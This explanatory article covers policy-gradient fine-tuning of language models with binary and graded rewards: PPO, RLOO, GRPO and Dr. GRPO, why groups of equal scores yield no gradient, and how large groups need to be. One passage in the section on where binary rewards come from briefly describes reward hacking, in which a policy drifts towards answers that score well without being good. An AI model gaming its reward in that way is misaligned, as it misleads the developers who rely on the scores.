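# Binary and graded rewards in policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models: why learning stalls and when graded scores restart it

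## How does policy-gradient fine-tuning turn a score into a change in the model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Pre-training on large bodies of text gives the model its initial probabilities. Developers then adjust them, often using reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. The model answers the same prompt several times, a checking program or a second model scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely. Policy-gradient algorithms make this change by following the gradient of the expected score.

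A binary reward scores an answer 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it does not. A graded reward has more than two levels and might measure, for example, how much faster a program runs. Binary rewards are simple, but when every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Whether a graded reward fixes this depends on how the scores are used to compute changes to the model's parameters.

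### Raising the expected reward

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. One complete answer sampled from the policy is a rollout, and its reward is $r(x,y)$. Training aims to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

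With a binary reward, the inner average is just the success probability $p$, the chance that one rollout passes the check.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, since the number of possible answers is astronomical. Nor can the optimiser differentiate the reward, which may come from a program that runs some tests and prints "pass". A short piece of algebra gets around both problems. For a fixed prompt,

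$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first step works because the reward does not depend on $\theta$, and the second because the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The result is again an average over the policy's own answers, $\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$, so a handful of rollouts is enough to estimate it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named updates of this form REINFORCE. He proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and is proportional to it when all parameters share one learning rate.

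The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is called the "score function" in statistics, which is unrelated to the score a checker gives. It is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the answer $y$ fastest. The reward multiplies this direction and so sets how far to move. A positive multiplier makes the sampled answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. Since all probabilities must sum to one, any probability one answer gains is lost by the others. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so when the reward arrives only at the end, every token gets the same multiplier. A mistake partway through an answer that ends up correct is therefore reinforced as much as the correct steps.

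If each answer's contribution to the update is weighted only by a reward of 0 or 1, wrong answers contribute nothing and the model learns only from right ones. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead scores wrong answers −1 and right answers +1, so the optimiser also makes wrong answers less likely. On average, though, the two scoring schemes give the same update, except that the second is twice as large.

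### Subtracting a baseline

The reason is that subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing in expectation. For any number $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The trainer may therefore replace $r$ with $r - b$. The number $b$ is called the baseline, and the difference $r - b$ is called the advantage. The advantage measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the baseline. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on other rollouts, but not on the rollout whose reward it corrects. If it depended on that rollout, it could not be factored out of the sum.

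A baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Take a toy policy with one parameter that answers correctly with probability $p$, where the score function is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. Let $p = 0.5$, and suppose the rewards are 11 and 10 rather than 1 and 0. A correct sample then contributes 5.5 to the gradient estimate and a wrong one contributes −5. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but the trainer would need about 44,000 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of that. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward of 10.5, both kinds of sample contribute exactly 0.25, so one sample is enough.

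Not every baseline helps this much, and some increase the variance. In the same toy policy at $p = 0.9$, with rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the mean reward raises the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.0009 to about 0.058. The constant that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of the score function, which equals the plain mean only if the squared length is uncorrelated with the reward. Williams wrote that his analysis gave no basis for choosing between baselines. The reasons for using the mean in language models are largely practical.

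The simplest mean to use as a baseline is a running average of all rewards so far in training, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes as a strong choice for something with no parameters. But this average ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. If it is 0.5, a correct answer to a question the model nearly always gets right earns an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong answer to a question it nearly always gets wrong earns −0.5, though both outcomes were expected. A better baseline is the expected reward on each particular prompt.

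### PPO and its critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets that expectation from a second neural network, called the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard choice for language models. The critic learns to predict the remaining reward by minimizing squared error. For a language model, it makes a prediction at every token from the prompt and the answer so far, so PPO can assign different advantages to tokens in the same rollout.

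PPO usually computes those advantages with a formula that has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting of later rewards, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction. Lower values replace part of the actual reward with the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong.

PPO also limits the size of the change. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so the trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the model no longer matches the one that produced the answers. PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips it to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio for a token with a positive advantage reaches 1.2, that token stops contributing to the gradient. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the update is the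 plain policy gradient.

According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the critic adds substantial memory and computation because it is typically another model about the same size as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, a reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting model used as an anchor. They also doubted that language models need the critic's noise reduction. A pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradient is less noisy than that of a robot that starts with random movements. In their experiments with rewards learned from human preferences, $\lambda = 1$ gave the best results of the values they tried, and an update without PPO's added components beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%.

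### Letting the rollouts judge each other

If the trainer samples several rollouts for the same prompt, their rewards already show what to expect there, and no critic is necessary. Call the number of rollouts $G$ and their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took over from a 2019 proposal by Kool and colleagues, uses the mean reward of the other rollouts as baseline:

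$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving out the rollout's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, so the estimate stays unbiased. The price is more sampling.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

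$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives this one number, and the update still uses PPO's clipped ratio. The first GRPO run, described in *DeepSeekMath*, sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model rather than a binary reward. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO became widespread after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

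A year later Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that two of GRPO's divisions distort the objective. One is the division of each rollout's loss by its length, which spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens and so favours long wrong answers over short ones. The other is the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both:

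$$A_i^{\text{Dr.\,GRPO}} = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

This seems to break the rule about baselines, since the group mean contains the rollout's own reward. The damage is only a constant factor. Write $b_i$ for the RLOO baseline. The rewards of the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Dr. GRPO's advantages are therefore RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates for this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that, of these operations on the rewards, only GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes what training maximises.

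Whether to keep that division is as much a matter of taste as of correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing it gives less weight to questions where only a few answers were right, which may be the questions the model could learn the most from.

### Where the zeros and ones come from

None of these formulas requires a binary reward. Binary rewards became common because the method of scoring answers changed. In the older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each answer a number on a continuous scale. Such a model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and a policy under training can drift towards answers that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University,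 cites reward hacking as the reason for dropping the reward model and using the correctness of the final answer instead.

This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *GRPO++* describes the two standard checkers. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution. For code, a sandbox runs the program against test cases. Both checks naturally give a yes-or-no result. Comparing mathematical answers is harder than it sounds because the same number can be written in many ways. For DAPO, a language model rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the new problem was $a+b+c$.

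A rule of this kind is as accurate on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that trainers can therefore drop the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, along with the frozen copy that the penalty requires. The policy is then the only one of PPO's four models left, since the group replaces the critic and the checker replaces the reward model.

Performance does not seem to suffer. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and tuned each algorithm separately. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 23.6% before training to 52.5% with PPO, 53.9% with REINFORCE and 56.3% with GRPO.

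### One group of eight

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and one answer is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean reward is 0.125. The correct answer's reward is 0.875 above the mean, and each wrong answer's reward is 0.125 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$.

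| Method | Advantage | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | reward minus mean of the other seven | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Dr. GRPO | reward minus group mean | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| GRPO | reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In each row the positive number is seven times the size of the negative one, so the advantages of the group add up to zero. The optimiser makes the tokens of the one correct answer more likely and pushes each wrong answer down a seventh as hard. Scores of +1 and −1, which DAPO uses, would double the first two rows and leave GRPO's unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives +2.47 and −0.35. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, to avoid dividing by zero.)

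GRPO's division makes the update from this group closer in size to that from a group where four of the eight answers are correct. In the evenly split group, the advantages are ±0.5 under Dr. GRPO and ±1 under GRPO. In the toy policy from earlier, the hard prompt's update is 44% as large as the evenly split prompt's under Dr. GRPO and 66% as large under GRPO. If all eight answers had been wrong, neither method would have produced an update.

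## Why does a group of equal scores teach the model nothing?

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the group's mean. If all eight are right, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1. In both cases no answer did better or worse than the baseline. The same goes for any shared reward $c$:

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = c - c = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

RLOO also gives an advantage of zero, because the other rollouts' rewards also average $c$. The optimiser multiplies each rollout's score function by its advantage, so a zero-variance group, one whose rollouts all earn the same reward, adds nothing to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the group's rollouts were wrong.

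GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is zero here, so its formula gives 0/0. Implementations either set the advantage to zero explicitly or add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExTra* that the reward-driven part of GRPO's clipped objective is then zero for all parameter values. Its gradient is therefore zero on every step the trainer takes with that batch, including later steps, after the policy has changed.

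### The update from a mixed group

The same algebra gives the update for groups that are not unanimous. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, with $0 < k < G$, and the rewards are 1 and 0. Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the score function of rollout $i$, $\bar{s}_+$ for its average over the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ for its average over the wrong ones. The mean reward is $k/G$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variance of the rewards is

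$$\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{G} - \left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2 = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

GRPO's advantage is $(1 - k/G)/\sigma = (G-k)/(G\sigma)$ for a correct rollout and $-k/(G\sigma)$ for a wrong one. The score functions of the correct rollouts add up to $k\,\bar{s}_+$ and those of the wrong rollouts to $(G-k)\,\bar{s}_-$. Averaging advantage times score over the group gives

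$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,k\,\bar{s}_+ - \frac{k}{G\sigma}\,(G-k)\,\bar{s}_-\right].$$

Both terms contain $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is $\sigma^2$, divided by $\sigma$. What remains is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The vector $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ points from the mean for the wrong rollouts towards the mean for the correct ones, and $\sigma$ sets how far the optimiser moves along it. Dr. GRPO does not divide by $\sigma$, so its update is $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$.

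Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, wrote the RLOO and GRPO updates this way, up to a constant, before the formula had a name. The identity holds exactly for the first gradient step on a batch, before clipping has any effect. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derived a version that includes clipping, in which GRPO's objective is $\sigma$ times the gap between the average clipped probability ratios of the correct and the wrong rollouts. The factor $\sigma$ therefore remains on later steps.

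For a group of eight the two factors are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO factor $\sigma$ | Dr. GRPO factor $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Both factors peak at an even split. Liu and colleagues complain that GRPO still gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts because they compare it with the gradient of the success probability $p$. That gradient shrinks like $\sigma^2$ towards the extremes, while GRPO's factor shrinks more slowly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The slope of that curve is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO weights a small gain in success probability by 2 at $p = 0.5$ and by 4.6 at $p = 0.05$.

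Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update. That is literally true only in the one-parameter toy policy, where $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ always equals 1. In a language model this vector has a length of its own, and some of that length is noise. If individual score functions scatter around their averages with total variance $v$, the difference of the two averages has variance

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{v}{G-k} = \frac{v}{G\sigma^2}.$$

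Multiplying the vector by $\sigma$ multiplies its variance by $\sigma^2$, so the variance is $v/G$ for every $k$. Under GRPO, the noise is therefore about equally large in all mixed groups, while the consistent part of the update shrinks as a group becomes lopsided. A group with one correct answer in eight may move the parameters nearly as far as an evenly split group, but less reliably in a useful direction.

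The direction also depends heavily on that one answer, whose advantage under GRPO is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight. A mixed group guarantees an update, but the update can make the model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single hard geometry problem for which it sometimes wrote the correct number with no reasoning. Within 58 steps, the average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on the 500-problem test MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

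### How often a group is unanimous

Rollouts for the same prompt are independent samples from the same policy. All $G$ succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success probability $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | <0.1% |
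| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

For prompts of middling difficulty, even small groups are nearly always mixed. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, the number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group rises steeply. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the trainer needs 59 rollouts at $p = 0.05$, 299 at $p = 0.01$ and 2,995 at $p = 0.001$. At exactly 0 or 1, no number of rollouts will produce a mixed group. It is also hard to tell a prompt the model can never solve from one it solves very rarely, because at $p = 0.001$ the model has a 60% chance of failing 512 times in a row.

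The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using a dataset's average success rate in it underestimates the share of zero-variance groups. Suppose a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 0.5, for which the table gives 0.8% at $G = 8$, but every group has zero variance. Because the formula is convex in $p$, any variation in difficulty between prompts raises the true share above the value calculated from the average. For real training sets, the share therefore has to come from per-prompt measurements, which a later section covers.

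### How large a group has to be

In GRPO, lopsided prompts lose more than the unanimous groups. In the toy policy the expected update is the average of $\sigma$ over random groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

As $G$ grows, $k/G$ approaches $p$ and this average approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average is lower for smaller groups, partly because unanimous groups contribute zero and partly because a small sample tends to understate the spread of the rewards. Bay and Yearick measure the shortfall with the ratio $\varphi = \mathbb{E}[\sigma]/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the fraction of the large-group gradient that a group of size $G$ produces on average.

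A second-order Taylor expansion gives a simple estimate. The function $f(m) = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$ has second derivative $-\tfrac14\,(p(1-p))^{-3/2}$ at $m = p$, and the observed success rate $k/G$ has variance $p(1-p)/G$. Half the product of the two is the correction to $f(p)$, which leads to

$$\varphi \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so reaching } 1-\varepsilon \text{ takes } G \approx \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

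This is Bay and Yearick's group-size law. The expansion is poor when unanimous groups are common (at $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ it gives 0.67, and the exact value is 0.54), so they also computed the exact group sizes. The estimates from the law stand in parentheses:

| Success probability $p$ | 90% of the large-group gradient | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
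| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

A prompt that the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to give 95% of the gradient that a large group would give, and a prompt that it solves one time in twenty needs 69. A fixed group size of eight is therefore adequate for the first prompt but gives about half of the large-group gradient for the second.

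This shortfall comes from GRPO's division by $\sigma$. Without it the expected factor is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p),$$

which is the same fraction of the true gradient, $(G-1)/G$, at every level of difficulty. RLOO, being unbiased, lacks even that constant.

Even with an unbiased estimator, a group of equal scores gives no update. Take the toy policy at $p = 0.05$ with groups of eight under RLOO. The true gradient is 0.0475. About 66% of groups give an update of exactly zero, and the remaining 34% give 0.141 on average, which makes 0.0475 overall. The long-run average is therefore correct, but the trainer generates eight rollouts for every group and gets a nonzero update from only about one group in three.

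Nor does the group-size law settle what size to use, because a trainer with a fixed budget of rollouts can afford fewer prompts if each gets more of them. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, work out this trade-off for RLOO, refining a result from Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. With $N$ rollouts in total, the mean squared error of the batch gradient is

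$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the sampling noise that remains even with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ is the noise from estimating the baseline with a few rollouts. Larger groups raise the first term and lower the last, and the error is smallest at $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the best size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues found that the best size also changes during training. They re-estimated it about every 50 steps, and their models did better than those trained with fixed group sizes.

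### What is left when the reward term is zero

The original GRPO objective also includes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. For a zero-variance group, the reward term is zero, so the update is $-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}$. This is also zero if the policy hasn't moved yet. Otherwise, the update pulls the policy back towards its starting point, even though the group's equal scores give no evidence for or against the change.

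*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this directly. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and collected 190 problems for which all the answers were right or all were wrong. When they ran GRPO on these problems alone, the advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the update even though its default coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, so there a group of equal scores contributes nothing to the update.

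A group of equal scores still takes up a place in the batch. DAPO trains on 512 prompts at a time. If half of the groups have equal scores and the trainer averages over all of them, the batch gradient is half as large as it would otherwise be. Optimisers such as AdamW, which DAPO uses, undo much of this shrinkage by rescaling the gradient by its recent size. But the batch still has only 256 useful prompts instead of 512, which makes the gradient about 1.4 times as noisy relative to its size. *DAPO* gives this growing variance in the gradient as a reason to discard groups with equal scores and sample replacements.

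### Why success removes prompts as well

The formula $p^G + (1-p)^G$ gives the same value when $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time at the start of training, 66% of that prompt's groups of eight have zero variance. As the model improves, this share falls to 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, then rises to 66% at $p = 0.95$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. The model learns most from the prompt when $p$ is near 0.5 and almost nothing when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. In DAPO's training, the proportion of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept rising.

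Bay and Yearick simulated the whole course of training with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter toy policy and a starting difficulty taken from measured solve rates. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, the share of zero-variance groups rose towards one as the policies mastered their prompts, matching the formula almost perfectly. This was expected because the simulated rollouts were independent draws by construction. The simulation also leaves out interactions between prompts, which matter in practice. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning from one can change the success probability on another.

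The training objective has more to gain from prompts the model usually fails. The success rate on a prompt can rise by 95 percentage points from $p = 0.05$, but by only 5 from $p = 0.95$. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, accordingly treat only all-wrong groups as a failure to be repaired. Hu and colleagues see a problem with all-correct groups too. They argue that a model trained on easy prompts settles into a narrow set of solution patterns, and that all-correct groups provide no training signal to preserve others.

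If the model gets worse at a prompt it had solved, wrong answers reappear, the groups become mixed and the updates resume. But while every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, that prompt produces no updates, so its success probability can rise only through what the model learns from other prompts.

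## Does the problem come from the group comparison or from the policy gradient itself?

The problem comes from both, and either can cause it alone. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time and the trainer samples two answers per prompt. Half of the groups then have equal scores and give no update, even though the toy policy's expected gradient is at its largest, because two answers are often too few to detect it. Now suppose the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the trainer samples 512 answers. More than 99% of the groups then contain both correct and incorrect answers, so the trainer can measure the gradient, but the toy policy's expected gradient is only 4% of its value at $p = 0.5$. Changing the baseline does not change this expected gradient.

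### A limit on the expected gradient

For a single prompt, write $V$ for the expected reward and $s$ for the score function of an answer. The gradient of $V$ is $\mathbb{E}[r\,s]$. Since $s$ averages to zero, subtracting $V$ from the reward leaves this unchanged:

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}[(r - V)\,s] = \text{Cov}(r, s).$$

The expected gradient is therefore the covariance between the reward and the score function. The length of an average is at most the average length, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the two factors:

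$$\|\nabla V\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r - V|\,\|s\|\,\big] \;\le\; \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

The gradient must be small when the policy's answers earn nearly the same reward. A baseline cannot remove this limit because it leaves the expected update unchanged. The same limit applies to a graded reward that gives nearly the same score to every likely answer.

For a binary reward, $\text{std}(r) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and there is also an exact formula. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient as

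$$\nabla V = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-),$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the mean score functions of all the correct and all the wrong answers the policy could give. Dr. GRPO's update approaches this as the group grows. GRPO's update keeps a single factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and so does the limit on its gradient in *Goldilocks RL* (2026). In the toy policy at $p = 0.01$, dividing by the standard deviation raises the expected gradient from 4% to 20% of its value at $p = 0.5$.

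The direction $g_+ - g_-$ remains even when the gradient is short, so a longer step can help. Suk and Duan show that a small step of length $\eta$ along a unit vector $w$ changes the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by about $\eta\, w \cdot (g_+ - g_-)$, whatever the value of $p$. But they also construct a case in which the success rate falls to zero because the steps overshoot, even though each one points in a good direction. In practice, many prompts also share one learning rate, so raising it for a stalled prompt lengthens the steps from other prompts' useful gradients by the same factor.

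High variance does not guarantee a large gradient. If a coin flip decides the reward, the reward's variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a binary reward, but its covariance with the answer is zero. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected gain from an update grows with the reward variance, but the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of that variance.

### Evidence from before GRPO

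Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified the problem before GRPO appeared. For rewards between −1 and 1 they proved that

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{std}(r)^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can influence the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. The exponent 2/3 comes from the method of proof. Since $\|s\|$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma$, the covariance argument gives the tighter limit $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma\,\text{std}(r)$.

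The 2023 theorem shows that a model can give a thousand different answers and still have a near-zero gradient if all of them are about equally bad. This is more common than the case researchers already knew about, in which the gradient vanishes because the policy almost always gives the same answer. Language models rarely do that, so the earlier result seemed to matter little for them.

PPO has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues showed that PPO's gradient differs from the plain policy gradient by at most a multiple of the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the answers. That distance is zero on the first step of each batch. *DGRO* (2025) extends the theorem to training on answers from an older policy, where the reward variance under that older policy limits the size of the gradient.

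Razin and colleagues tested this in practice by running PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose outputs had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its outputs scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO, but 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on reference answers. PPO doesn't compare outputs within a group, and the rewards were text-similarity metrics and learned reward models, so the problem can occur without group comparisons or binary scores.

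Poor sampling could still have been the cause, since a model that never produces a good answer cannot learn from one. To test this, the researchers used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded one label with +1 and the others with −1, and for some examples they gave the +1 to a label the model had learned to avoid. On those examples, policy gradient made very slow progress even with exact gradients, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward. This happened with all three combinations of model and dataset. For a simplified linear model, they proved that policy gradient needs time of order at least $1/\text{std}(r)^2$, while supervised fine-tuning needs time of order at most $\ln(1/\text{std}(r))$. At a reward standard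 deviation of 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constant factors.

On NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 with default settings. The usual adjustments (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or a bonus for randomness) lowered it to between 0.011 and 0.080. Adding a supervised phase before PPO raised it to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full phase.

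Too much supervised training can bring the problem back. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a model that started from a 5.8-epoch checkpoint fell to a 2% success rate by step 200 of reinforcement learning. If every prompt had that success rate, about 85% of groups of eight responses would have equal scores. The true share was probably higher, because 2% is an average across prompts.

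### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A low spread can come from the reward as well as from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the earlier theorem to learned reward models. Developers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs a model ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the gradient depends on the distances between them, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce almost no gradient.

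Training that starts with a small gradient could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly, but the researchers ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long.

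They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and trained it with RLOO. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers, and built a sixth reward by compressing the ground-truth scores while keeping their order. They first put the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$.

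| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
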